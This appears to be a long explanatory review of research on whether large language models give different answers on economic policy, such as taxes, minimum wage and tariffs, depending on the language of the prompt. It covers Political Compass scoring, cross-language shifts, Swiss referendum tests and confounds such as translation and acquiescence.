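# Do language models take different positions on economic policy in different languages?

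## What would count as a change of position

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to continue a piece of writing by training on very large amounts of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek run on these models, and one model typically serves people who write in English, German, Spanish, Mandarin and many other languages. Some of them ask about economic policy questions on which informed people disagree, such as whether tariffs protect jobs, how heavily to tax the rich, and what to do about automation. Here, a model's position means the answer it gives, or the side it favours, on such a question, without implying that it holds a lasting belief.

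Researchers have asked whether that position depends on the prompt language (the language in which the user writes the question), and several have measured shifts. Hardly anyone would notice a shift in ordinary use. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) point out in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* that users cannot compare their answers with those the same product gives in a language they do not use.

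Suppose one model is asked the same question in English, German and Spanish: "Should the minimum wage go up?", "Sollte der Mindestlohn steigen?", "¿Debería subir el salario mínimo?" The German answer might be drier in tone than the English one. The Spanish answer might focus on rents and low pay and the English one on small restaurants, with accurate facts in both. One answer might predict job losses where another predicts almost none. One might recommend a rise and another advise waiting, or the model might decline to take a side.

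Only some differences between a model's answers in two languages amount to a change of position. A drier tone does not change the substance. If the model refuses to answer in one language and recommends a higher minimum wage in another, users get unequal service, but the model has not taken opposing positions. Differences in the choice of facts are harder to classify. An answer that lists four drawbacks of a higher minimum wage and one benefit can favor one side without recommending anything, and a test that records only a final yes or no will miss this. Opposite recommendations seem to be the clearest case, though they can have different causes.

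### Facts, values and whose minimum wage

Any judgment on economic policy contains an empirical claim about what the policy does. For a tariff, the claim might be about how much of the import tax is passed on to shop prices. For the minimum wage, it is often about how many jobs are lost. Economists have not settled that question. *The effect of minimum wages on employment* (2025) cites many studies that found losses and several recent ones that dispute those findings. IAB (2025), a German labour research institute, concluded that past increases in Germany had harmed employment only slightly. People's expectations about a policy's effects also vary with their politics. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) gives the effect of a minimum wage increase on employment as an example where ideologies disagree about the direction of the effect, and the effect of an oil price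 shock on inflation as an example where they agree.

Suppose a model is asked about the same policy change in the same country, and predicts heavy job losses when it answers in English but slight ones when it answers in Spanish. The evidence is the same in both cases, so at least one forecast is wrong or stated with more confidence than the evidence allows. This is a problem of accuracy, and research can in principle settle which answer is worse.

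How to weigh values, such as equality against growth or higher pay for many workers against lost jobs for a few, is a separate matter. When Spain raised its minimum wage in February 2026, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called the increase "a matter of social justice", according to the prime minister's office (La Moncloa, 2026). He also noted that the wage had gone from €735 in 2018 to €1,221. Anyone can check those figures, but no statistic can confirm or refute his remark about justice.

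In an invented example, a minimum wage increase gives a million workers €1,000 more a year each, or €1 billion in all, and eliminates 10,000 jobs. Someone who treats each lost job as equal to €50,000 of lost pay puts the harm at €500 million and supports the increase. Someone who accepts the same forecast but treats each lost job as equal to €150,000 puts the harm at €1.5 billion and opposes it. A person who keeps the €50,000 weight but expects 30,000 lost jobs also puts the harm at €1.5 billion and opposes the increase. A reader therefore cannot tell from the recommendation alone whether the forecast or the weight changed. Both can also change while the recommendation stays the same. Someone who expects 30,000 lost jobs and treats each as equal to €20,000 puts the harm at €600 million and supports the increase, as the first person did.

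When a model weighs considerations differently in two languages, there is no factual error to correct. Speakers of the two languages get different political advice from the same product, and people disagree about whether that is a fault or a reasonable adaptation.

A model's answer may also depend on the implied country, which is the country it takes a question to be about when the user names none, as in "Should the minimum wage go up?" In the United States, the federal minimum is $7.25 an hour, unchanged since 2009 and still the rate in 20 states, according to Stanton (2026), *Jeffries says minimum wage must "be raised"*. Germany's minimum has been €13.90 an hour since January 2026 and rises to €14.60 in January 2027, according to *Der Mindestlohn*, a leaflet from the German labour ministry (BMAS). Spain sets a daily and a monthly minimum, €40.70 and €1,221 for 2026, in a decree in its official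 gazette (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2026). A model could recommend an increase in English and waiting in German because it starts from different minimum wages, even if it uses the same forecasting method and values in both languages.

Even if a question names the country, answers in different languages may assume different minimum wages, because the minimum can vary within a country. The US Department of Labor's *State Minimum Wage Laws*, updated in July 2026, lists a minimum wage of $14.00 an hour in Alaska and $15.15 in Arizona, while Alabama has no minimum wage law of its own.

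Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested how often chatbots infer a country from the language of a prompt. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", with no clues to a place, and gave them to seven American and Chinese models in English and Mandarin. An annotator labelled each of the 2,520 responses by the country whose rules it described. With no added instructions, the American models used US rules in 29 percent of their English responses and Chinese rules in 43 percent of their Chinese ones. The Chinese models used Chinese rules in 8 percent of their English responses and 62 percent of their Chinese ones. Many of the remaining responses compared countries or stayed general. When the models were told to give only one answer, 74.5 percent of all English responses assumed the United States and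 53.3 percent of all Chinese responses assumed China. All seven models showed the pattern. Because the prompts asked about rules and not opinions, the experiment shows which country a model assumed but not which side it would take.

This is more complicated for most languages than it appears from English and Mandarin. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) counted 20 countries with at least a million native Spanish speakers, including the United States, compared with three for German. They asked 32 models 44 factual questions, such as the retirement age or the number of paid vacation days, in 12 languages and without naming a place. In Spanish, the answers favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over countries such as Bolivia and Honduras. Across the languages other than English, the models' answers fitted the United States about 50 percent of the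 time, compared with the 26 percent expected by coincidence.

This seems to conflict with Wang and Suresh, who almost never saw a Chinese prompt produce a purely American answer. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team counted. In the larger study, the US answer most often appeared beside a correct local one; it replaced the local answer entirely in 6.5 percent of responses. A user in Madrid who asks about the minimum wage is therefore more likely to get an unrequested paragraph about the US added to the Spanish answer than an answer about the US alone. That paragraph can still change which wage level seems normal to the user.

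Language can have a real effect by changing which country a question implies, but this also changes the question, so the two answers cannot contradict each other. Opposite recommendations show a change of position only when both concern the same proposal in the same place.

### How a multilingual model is made

Developers build language models in stages, and language can affect the result at each stage. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of text, the pretraining corpus, to predict each word or fragment of a word from the ones before it. Training on text in any language adjusts the same set of internal numbers, so something the model learned from English text can appear in a Spanish answer.

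Languages do not contribute equally to the training data. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15.6 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), and by the figures that Wang and Suresh cite, only about 8 percent were multilingual text in languages other than English, or roughly 1.2 trillion tokens for all of those languages together. The content also differs. German writing about the Mindestlohn (minimum wage) is largely about Germany's own, with German wage figures and parties. Wang and Suresh suggest that English phrases such as "income tax" and "labor union" may often occur near the names of American agencies and laws, and that this is one possible reason for the American default, but their experiment could not test it.

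A model fresh from pretraining only continues text, so it might follow a question about taxes with more questions. Post-training makes it an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then have people or other AI systems compare answers and train the model to produce the kind they prefer. A company can use this stage to make a model give both sides of a tax dispute or decline to choose between them, and may do this more thoroughly in some languages than in others. Levy Yeyati and colleagues list supervision after training among the things that differ between languages, along with the volume of text, how it frames issues and its vocabulary for institutions. Post-training can also change the implied country. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after post-training and found more US answers afterwards. The post-trained models tended to list answers for several countries,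 usually including the United States.

Many products also search the web, often in the user's language, and the model draws on the pages returned as well as its training. A search for "Mindestlohn" will mostly return pages from German newspapers and ministries, while one for "salario mínimo" may return pages from Spain, Mexico or Colombia. Two answers can therefore differ because of the pages, even when the model is the same. Providers may also add instructions or local settings that outsiders cannot see. For that reason, Wang and Suresh present their findings as the behaviour of deployed systems and draw no conclusion about the models in isolation.

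### What can pass for an effect of language

Even when the country is fixed, a gap between two languages may have a duller explanation. Researchers have four in particular to rule out.

Translating a statement can change its meaning. The English statement "Large companies should pay higher taxes" becomes a stronger demand in Spanish if the translator writes "deben" (must) instead of "deberían" (should), which is the closer match.

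Models can also give different answers to two phrasings with the same practical content within a single language. In English, for example, a model might support "raising the minimum wage" but oppose "forcing employers to pay higher wages". A translator has to choose one of many possible phrasings, and that choice can determine the result.

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. For example, a model might agree that the government should cut taxes on business and, when asked separately, agree that it should raise them. If this tendency is stronger in German than in English, and most statements in a questionnaire count agreement as left-wing, the model will score further left in German even if its views on policy are the same in both languages. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, guard against this by pairing each statement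 with a reworded version and a politically reversed one. Under their definition, a model that argues for both sides has no political bias.

Finally, chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. A model that backs a higher minimum wage in seven runs out of ten in both English and German will give opposite answers in the two languages 42 percent of the time if a researcher asks only once in each.

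Repeating each question is a fairly easy way to account for chance variation in the answers. The effects of translation and wording are harder to separate from the effect of language, because asking a question in Spanish requires choosing Spanish words for it. Levy Yeyati and colleagues ran independent translations and paraphrases of their questionnaire alongside the official versions, but they still describe what they measured as the joint effect of language and questionnaire version.

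### What the studies measure

Most of the available evidence concerns political ideology in general. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that research in the field mainly tests English-centred models and relies on surveys written for people. One popular survey is the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. Of its 62 statements, 18 count towards the economic axis and 43 towards the social one. A study can therefore report that a model's position on the Compass changed even if most of the change came from items on authority or sexual morality.

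A total score is a poor guide to what a model will recommend on wages or trade, because the effect of language can depend on the question. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026), which reviews the survey studies, describes work that found this. Longer written answers are closer to what users see. *Clash of Languages* (2026) examines such answers from 11 models in 16 languages, but its 14 topics are socio-political, a wider field than economics.

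Few studies look at economic policy alone, and those tend to compare models or countries rather than languages. *Left Leaning Models* (2025) had several models score a fiscal stimulus from 0 to 100 and compared their scores. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had four models divide up social budgets for Spain and Germany. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) varied the prompt language in decisions that trade a user's money against inconvenience, and found that language altered the choices more than any other change to the prompt. It describes the effect of language on economic decisions as previously unstudied. However, those choices concern one person's time and money, so they bear on tax or trade policy only by analogy.

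## Redistribution, taxes and the role of the state

Most of the evidence on whether language models' economic positions vary by language comes from the Political Compass, a test with official versions in many languages. Its left-right economic axis covers attitudes to markets, redistribution and the role of the state.

### From answers to a score

Each of the test's 62 statements has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. *Navigating the Political Compass* (Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin, 2025) includes the full list. The 18 economic statements include "The rich are too highly taxed", "Protectionism is sometimes necessary in trade" and "Controlling inflation is more important than controlling unemployment". Most express broad principles about corporations, markets and public spending. Only one is about whether taxes are too high, and none mentions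 the minimum wage.

*Same Model, Different Politics?*, an April 2026 working paper by Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, lists the points for each possible answer to every statement. Disagreeing that the rich are too highly taxed counts as −5 and strongly disagreeing as −7, while agreeing counts as 0 and strongly agreeing as +1. Left-wing statements are scored in the opposite direction, so strongly disagreeing that protectionism is sometimes necessary counts as +8. To get the economic score, researchers add up the points for the 18 statements, divide the total by 8 and add 0.38. Scores run from −10 on the left to +10 on the right. A model that switches from agreeing to disagreeing that the rich are too highly taxed therefore moves 0.625 points to the left.

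The official scoring rule is secret, so researchers have to reconstruct it. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, submitted 372 random sets of answers to the website and worked out the points from the scores it returned. They found that the economic score shifts more easily than the social one because it rests on fewer statements, each with more weight. Moving from one extreme answer to the other on an economic statement changes the economic score by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 for a social statement. If a model answered at random, its economic score would typically be about 2 points from the average, 1.6 times as far as its social score.

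### Five models in three languages

In October 2026, Levy Yeyati and colleagues published a fuller study, which compares the effect of language with the effects of translation, wording and chance. They gave the official English, Spanish and French versions of the test to five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral, and Qwen-2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each model received one statement at a time, with no memory of earlier ones, and had to reply with a single number from 0 to 3. The researchers asked every question four times at a temperature of 0.5, which leaves some randomness in the answers. Only nine of the 3,720 planned answers were missing or unusable.

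These are the economic scores, averaged over the four runs:

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.651 | −3.526 | −0.870 |
| GPT-4o | −5.683 | −5.745 | −6.620 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.714 | −5.808 | −7.433 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.276 | −6.276 | −5.964 |
| Mistral Large | −4.870 | −6.589 | −6.183 |

A language shift is the difference between one model's scores on the same questions in two languages. For French and English on the economic axis, the formula is:

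shift = (1/8) × Σ (points in French − points in English)

The sum covers every economic statement that the model answered in both languages, with the points for each statement averaged over the four runs. Because each comparison is between answers to the same statement, a missing answer cannot create a shift by itself. The constant 0.38 cancels because it is the same in both scores.

GPT-5.2's points add up to −48.75 in English and −62.5 in French. Dividing the difference of −13.75 by 8 gives a shift of −1.719, from −5.714 in English to −7.433 in French. This is equivalent to switching from agreeing to disagreeing on almost three statements like the one about taxing the rich, but a shift can also come from many small changes, such as "disagree" becoming "strongly disagree".

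A shift might depend on a few unusual statements. To test this, the researchers recalculated the shift 10,000 times, each time using a random draw from the original 18 economic statements, with some repeated and others left out. They treated a shift as robust if at least the middle 90 percent of the results fell on one side of zero. For GPT-5.2's shift in French, even the middle 99 percent did. That shift is also almost four times its standard deviation across the four runs, so chance variation in the answers is unlikely to explain it.

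GPT-3.5 moved in the opposite direction and much further. Compared with its English score, its Spanish score was 2.125 points to the right and its French score 4.781 points to the right, the largest shift between any two official versions of the test. Two generations later, the same company's model moved left in French and hardly at all in Spanish. An audit of an old model is therefore weak evidence of how its successor will respond to a change of language.

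Qwen-2.5 had no robust shift on either axis. Its average economic score was identical in English and Spanish because answers that were further left in Spanish cancelled out others that were further right. The shift ranged from about −0.69 to +0.69 when the researchers resampled the statements, which could not happen if every answer had matched.

### Different translations and different wording

Before looking at any answers, the researchers checked the official Spanish translation of all 62 statements and marked ten whose meaning differed from the English. These ten accounted for 17 percent of the total movement on the economic axis between English and Spanish, and removing them did not change the direction of any robust shift.

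For a stronger check, they translated the English test again with DeepL, a machine translation system, and put the new versions to all five models. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 statements came out differently from the official version. They also paraphrased the test in all three languages by translating it into German and back. The economic shifts from English under each version were as follows, with a dagger marking the robust ones:

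| Model | Spanish: official | Spanish: DeepL | Spanish: paraphrased | French: official | French: DeepL | French: paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.125† | +2.656† | −0.031 | +4.781† | +5.625† | +2.594† |
| GPT-4o | −0.062 | −0.625 | −1.906† | −0.938 | −1.917† | −2.031 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.094 | +0.250 | −1.031† | −1.719† | −1.625† | −3.062† |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.000 | +0.594 | −1.469† | +0.312 | −0.469 | −0.500 |
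| Mistral Large | −1.719† | −1.188 | −1.562† | −1.312 | −1.750† | −1.531 |

The new translations mostly reproduced the original results. Across both axes and all three language pairs, 12 of the 13 robust shifts found with the official translations kept their direction and stayed robust. The exception was on the economic axis, where Mistral Large's shift to the left in Spanish shrank from −1.719 to −1.188 and was no longer robust. Six other shifts were robust only with the new translations. The official translations therefore cannot fully explain the shifts, although the choice of translation affects which models appear to shift.

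Paraphrasing the test changed the results more. GPT-3.5's Spanish shift of +2.125 disappeared, and its French shift fell by almost half. GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Qwen-2.5, which had barely moved in Spanish under the official wording, moved clearly to the left. A researcher who had used only the paraphrased test would have concluded that Spanish shifts most models to the left.

The English version may be part of the reason. For four of the five models, the paraphrased English test gave an economic score between 0.9 and 2.5 points further right than the official English test. Shifts are measured against the English score, so when that score moves right, the Spanish score looks further left even if it has not changed. The researchers collected the two sets of English answers in separate sessions, so they do not attribute the whole difference to wording. Still, the gap between the two English tests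 was as large as many of the shifts between languages.

GPT-5.2's move to the left in French is the best-supported economic result among the newer models because it is robust under all three versions, but its size ranges from 1.6 to 3.1 points.

### A questionnaire with more concrete statements

The same team also used the Political Coordinates Test from the website IDRlabs. Half of its 36 statements are economic, and many are closer to actual policy disputes. The list in Levy Yeyati and colleagues' April paper includes statements on whether the minimum wage does more harm than good, whether the government should redistribute wealth from rich to poor, and whether import tariffs protect jobs. The test has no official scoring rule like the Political Compass's, so the researchers wrote their own.

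In the October study, the models that shifted and the direction of their shifts differed between the two tests. On the second test, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large all gave more left-wing economic answers in Spanish than in English. Of those three, only Mistral Large moved left in Spanish on both tests. GPT-3.5 moved right only on the first test.

The results conflicted even more sharply in the April experiment. It used a temperature of 0 and had the models answer both as themselves and as supporters of five Argentine political movements, so its figures are not comparable with those from October. Averaged over all the roles, Qwen-2.5's Spanish answers were to the right of its English ones on the Political Compass but to the left on the IDRlabs test, and both differences were too large to dismiss. The two tests used the same models, languages and roles, which suggests that the conflict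 came from the choice of questions and the way they were scored.

The April paper also breaks the Political Compass shifts down by statement. GPT-5.2's average economic score was about 0.3 points further right in Spanish, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The statement that the rich are too highly taxed alone contributed 0.36 points to the right, and the shifts from the other 17 statements roughly cancelled out. For someone interested in tax policy, that one answer matters more than the total, but a single statement in one translation is weak evidence about how the model would discuss taxes in Spanish.

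### Which model is further left?

People often use these tests to compare models, for example to say that one company's chatbot is further left than another's, but the result can depend on the language of the test. Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared all ten pairs of five models and counted how many pairs switched order when the test moved from English to another language. On the economic axis, four pairs switched in Spanish and four in French. On the social axis, four switched in Spanish and five in French.

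All four economic reversals in Spanish occur because Mistral Large moves from the furthest right of the five models in English to the furthest left in Spanish. Three of the four also appear with the DeepL translation.

The count makes the change look larger than it is, because the models' scores start out so close together. In English, each of the three OpenAI models is only 0.03 points from the next. Changing one answer in one of the four runs from "agree" to "strongly agree" on the statement about taxing the rich can produce a gap that small. Across all ten pairs, the average gap in English is 0.575 points, while the average Spanish shift, ignoring direction, is 0.8, so even a modest shift can move one model past another. The average Spanish shift is only about a tenth of the full range of economic scores in the study.

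Reversals in the order of two models are least reliable when the models end up with nearly equal scores. In French, Qwen-2.5 scores just 0.22 points to the right of Mistral Large, reversing their English order, but the English order returns with the DeepL translation.

### Larger surveys

Other researchers have covered far more languages, with fewer checks on each. Helwe and colleagues gave the Political Compass test to 15 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen, in the 33 official languages of the world's 50 most populous countries. They used machine translation throughout. For comparison, they also asked the questions in English and assigned the model a nationality by starting the prompt with a phrase such as "As an Italian citizen".

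On average, a model's individual results lay 3.15 points from its average position on the two axes when the language changed, and 1.24 points when only the nationality changed. Writing to a model in Italian seems to affect its answers more than telling it in English that it is Italian. But only the change of language involved translating the statements, so some of the extra distance may come from translation errors.

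Averaged over all the models, the economic score was −3.14 in English with assigned nationalities and closer to the centre, at −1.24, across the different languages. GPT-4o went from −4.55 to −2.99 and GPT-4o mini from −5.84 to −2.12, but the largest Llama model moved further left, from −1.39 to −2.70. Every model's average stayed left of zero, though one of the smaller Llama models averaged only −0.01.

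This may not mean that models are more moderate on economics outside English, because a model can also score near the centre by giving the same answer to every statement. In Thai, every model answered "strongly disagree" throughout, which the researchers thought might be due to a faulty translation. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model that always gives this answer would score 0.0 on the economic axis. The test has as many economic statements that lean left as lean right, so rejecting all of them puts a model almost exactly in the centre.

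Random answers also average out to zero. When Debevc and colleagues tested the smallest Gemma 3 model, it scored near the centre, and its individual answers leaned left exactly as often as they would by chance. For the largest Gemma 3 model, 71 percent of the economic answers leaned left. A model that understands English well and another language poorly could therefore look left-wing in English and centrist in the other language without hedging or changing its position. This may explain some of the shifts in the 33-language survey, especially as the models completed the test in only 14 to 28 of the languages.

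Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used the official versions of the statements in 14 languages instead of machine translations. They tested seven open models, which anyone can download, from the Llama, Qwen and Aya families. They put each statement to the models with 11 different introductions, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition". For each of the 91 pairs of languages, they tested whether the scores differed by more than chance would explain.

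On the economic axis, the largest model in each family had more language pairs with differing scores than the smallest. The number of pairs rose from 13 to 33 for Qwen, from 2 to 25 for Llama and from 36 to 44 for Aya. This may be partly because larger models respond more consistently to a statement's content, which makes any difference easier to detect. The test varied the wording of the introductions but not of the statements, so it cannot separate the effect of a language from the effect of the official translation into it. The counts also don't measure how far apart the scores are.

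The September 2026 survey by Debevc and colleagues gives a better idea of how large the differences between languages are. They tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages and sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and order of options for each version of a model. Changing the language typically moved scores about 0.5 to 0.8 points from a model's own average, a range that covers both axes together. Two particular languages can be further apart than this. Language was one of the strongest influences on the scores, along with the phrasing of the instructions and the answer format.

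Debevc and colleagues also compared languages while having the models play political roles, such as a left-wing libertarian or a right-wing authoritarian. The role usually determined the broad region of the score in every language, and the language shifted it slightly within that region. They take this as a sign that the models apply roughly the same political map across languages, and that translation and word choice cause some drift. That is plausible when the prompt names an ideology, but it is less clear that it holds when a user asks about a tax without mentioning politics.

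### Does any language lean left?

Some studies report a lean for particular languages, but they disagree about which. Gurgurov and colleagues found English among the furthest left for most models, with Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian often closer to the centre or further right. The smaller Aya model was right of centre on economics in Turkish. According to the summary by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found in *Bias Beyond Borders* that, among the European languages, English answers were slightly more conservative on economics and German answers were more progressive. They reused the 50-country survey to test GPT-3.5, GPT-5, Claude, Gemma, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B.

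In the three-language study, French moved GPT-3.5 far to the right and GPT-5.2 to the left, so the study does not settle the disagreement. If a language had a fixed lean, models from the same company should at least move in the same direction. Debevc and colleagues found that the languages with the least training text (Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian) could move the scores about as much as French or German.

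The models' overall position on economics is more consistent than the shifts between languages. All five models in the three-language study scored left of zero in English, Spanish and French, although GPT-3.5 only just did so in French with the DeepL translation. Zero is a point that the test's creators chose, not the position of the average voter in France or Mexico. Debevc and colleagues point out that the political centre differs between countries and that the statements have hardly changed since 2001. The test still counts support for protectionism as left-wing, for instance, even though a Republican president has raised tariffs.

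The forced choice is a further limitation, because few users ask a chatbot to answer a question about taxes with a number from 0 to 3. In an English-only experiment, Debevc and colleagues let models write an answer before choosing an option. The economic scores of Qwen 3 models moved another 0.33 points to the left on average when the models first reasoned at length. None of these studies tested whether that effect is the same in other languages.

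For a user in Paris or Madrid, a shift of one or two points on the Political Compass is a reason to check a model's answers, but it does not show which policy the model would favour. The test's broad statements may also exaggerate the differences between languages. Levy Yeyati and colleagues note that a test with concrete policy proposals in five Western European languages found very few differences.

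## Votes and party proposals

A Political Compass statement such as "The rich are too highly taxed" does not specify the country, the tax or the level of income, so a model may assume different ones in French and in English. Questions on Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, are much more specific. For example, "Should Switzerland introduce a national minimum wage of CHF 4,000 per month?" specifies the same country, measure and amount in every language.

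Real proposals also often have drawbacks that can change the answer. Someone who thinks pensions are too low might still vote against an increase that raises payroll taxes. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models the Smartvote questionnaire and also asked them to vote in real Swiss referendums. In German, the models generally agreed most with left-wing parties on Smartvote, but in the referendums five of the eight agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte. Barmettler's preferred explanation is that left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that is more cautious about specific bills will agree with them less, even if its general principles stay the same.

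Barmettler asked the Smartvote questions only in German, so this comparison can't show whether concrete proposals also make a model's answers more alike across languages. The referendum test comes closer to testing this because it used four languages.

Researchers who use real proposals must also decide how much of the surrounding text to include, since it may contain arguments for one side. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) has models vote on Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliamentary motions and keeps only the clauses that propose an action. Barmettler used the booklets that the Swiss government sends to voters.

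### Swiss referendums in four languages

The booklets appear in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. Barmettler used 48 federal votes held between March 2021 and March 2026, on subjects including taxation, healthcare, immigration, energy and farming. Nine models received the title and date of each vote and text from the booklet, with an instruction in the same language as the text to answer only yes or no. The main test used only the booklet's short summary, without the arguments for and against. Each model answered once per version, at a temperature of 0. The title and date stayed in German, which may have made the answers slightly more alike.

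Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of the German questions in the main test, so the results cover the other eight models:

| Model | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh | Same answer in all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
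| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

GPT-5.4 gave differing answers on one of the 48 votes and Claude on three. Llama did so on 20 and Mistral on 24.

Grok and Qwen have the same consistency score, but Grok's is less impressive. Grok rejects almost every proposal, so its answers would match in all four languages about 61 percent of the time by chance, compared with about 12 percent for Qwen, which approves about half of the proposals.

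A model's answers can also change between languages without much effect on its yes rate. DeepSeek's yes rate varied by only six percentage points, although its answer depended on the language in almost one vote out of five, because changes from yes to no mostly cancelled out changes from no to yes. When Barmettler tested whether each model leaned towards yes more in one language than in another, only Llama and Mistral showed differences too large to put down to chance, and all of Llama's involved Italian.

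Mistral approved 17 percent of the proposals in German and 82 percent in Romansh. The Romansh figure leaves out refusals, which made up 42 percent of its responses in that language. Across the 48 votes, Mistral gave about 20 refusals, 23 yeses and 5 noes in Romansh. Its yes rate would be 48 percent if every refusal counted as a no and 90 percent if every refusal counted as a yes. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but even the lower figure is almost three times the German one. Mistral approved only 8 proposals in German, so it must have rejected in German at least 15 of the 23 it approved in Romansh.

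Refusals also affect the consistency score. If Mistral refused to answer a question in Romansh, the score is based only on its answers in the other languages, so fewer answers have to match. Its score of 50 percent would probably have been lower if it had answered every question.

In German, Mistral mostly voted no whether a yes was the progressive or the conservative choice, so its differences between languages don't mean that it is left-wing in one and right-wing in another. It rejected 78 percent of the progressive proposals and 88 percent of the conservative ones, a difference that chance could explain. Barmettler reads the no votes as an aversion to change. Llama seems to have the opposite habit in Italian, probably because of acquiescence. It approved about 45 of the 48 proposals, which must include most of the 23 progressive ones and most of the 17 conservative ones.

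Barmettler doesn't break the language results down by topic, so the study has no separate figures for taxation or other economic subjects. Based on the totals, the two most consistent models, GPT-5.4 and Claude, changed their answers on at most one and three economic votes respectively. For Llama and Mistral, the totals don't show whether few or most of the changed answers were on economic votes.

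GPT-5.4's consistency may partly come from memorised results. Its German answers matched the actual result in 47 of the 48 referendums, and its training data may have included news reports of those results. A memorised result would be the same in every language, and the German title and date would help a model identify the vote. Barmettler compared referendums held before and after the models' release dates and found no significant drop in matches with the real outcome. However, the two models with published figures, Command A and Llama, each had only eight referendums after their release. A model that relies on memorised results might be less consistent on proposals that have not yet been put to a vote.

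Llama's and Mistral's answers depended more on the language than on the amount of information. Barmettler repeated the test with background facts added, and again with the full booklet, which includes both sides' arguments. The models gave the same answer in all three versions in 81 to 96 percent of cases, well above Llama's and Mistral's consistency across languages.

Whether a voter gets an answer can depend on the language of the question. With the short summaries, Gemini refused 54 percent of the questions in Romansh, far fewer than in German, and with the full booklet it refused only 13 percent. Grok refused more often with longer texts, rejecting 50 to 73 percent of the questions in French and 22 to 27 percent of those in German.

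French-speaking and German-speaking cantons often vote differently in Swiss referendums, particularly on welfare, the military and relations with the EU. The models' answers in French and German didn't reproduce those gaps. This result doesn't support the idea that models' answers in each language reflect the views of the local public that speaks it, but with 48 votes, the test had only about a 55 percent chance of detecting a moderate relationship.

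### Party proposals in five languages

*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2026) tested 15 models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian on 239 voting advice statements. These are concrete policy proposals from European websites that match voters with parties. Levy Yeyati and colleagues contrasted this test with their own. Most of the models were fairly small, and the best known was GPT-3.5.

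Before comparing languages, the researchers checked whether each model gave consistent answers when the wording changed. They paraphrased each statement three times, negated it once and wrote one opposite version. They combined the original and these five variants with six differently worded sets of instructions and both orders of the answer options, which made 72 prompts per statement. Each model answered every prompt 30 times, giving 516,240 responses per model and language. A stable model should give the same answer to a paraphrase and switch sides when the statement is reversed. Only six models passed at least half of the checks on average: GPT-3.5, Mixtral 8x7B, Command R, Aya 23, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5.

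For these six, Weeber and colleagues scored each statement from −1 to +1, based on how many responses supported each side. They also sorted the statements into eight policy areas, three of them economic. Expansion of the welfare state covers 38 statements, liberal economic policy (support for free markets) 55, and restrictive financial policy (roughly, tight control of public finances) 29.

With all policy areas and models taken together, no language differed significantly from English. The clearest exception was the environment, where the models supported more protection in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. Individually, only Command R, Aya 23 and GPT-3.5 differed significantly between languages, and only on the environment and the welfare state. None of the six models differed significantly between languages on liberal economic policy or restrictive financial policy. Most of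 the models leaned left on average, and Mixtral 8x7B leaned furthest left.

This is good evidence against a broad economic lean that changes with language, at least in these models, but weaker evidence about individual proposals. For each policy area, the researchers compared the spread of scores across the five languages, without pairing each statement with its translation. A model could support a wealth tax and oppose rent control in German, then do the reverse in French. The spread of scores would be the same in both languages, so the test would show no difference, even though a user would get opposite advice on both policies.

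The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest. Barmettler's consistency score counts every vote on which an answer changed, while Weeber and colleagues looked for changes that all go the same way. When Barmettler also looked for a general lean towards yes or no, six of the eight models showed no significant language effect.

### The Wahl-O-Mat in German and English

The Wahl-O-Mat is a voting advice website run by Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. Its 38 statements for the 2025 federal election include proposals to raise the top rate of income tax, keep the constitutional limit on government borrowing, raise the minimum wage to €15 and abolish the EU's increased tariffs on Chinese electric cars. About a third of the statements are economic. The rest cover subjects such as asylum, Ukraine and abortion.

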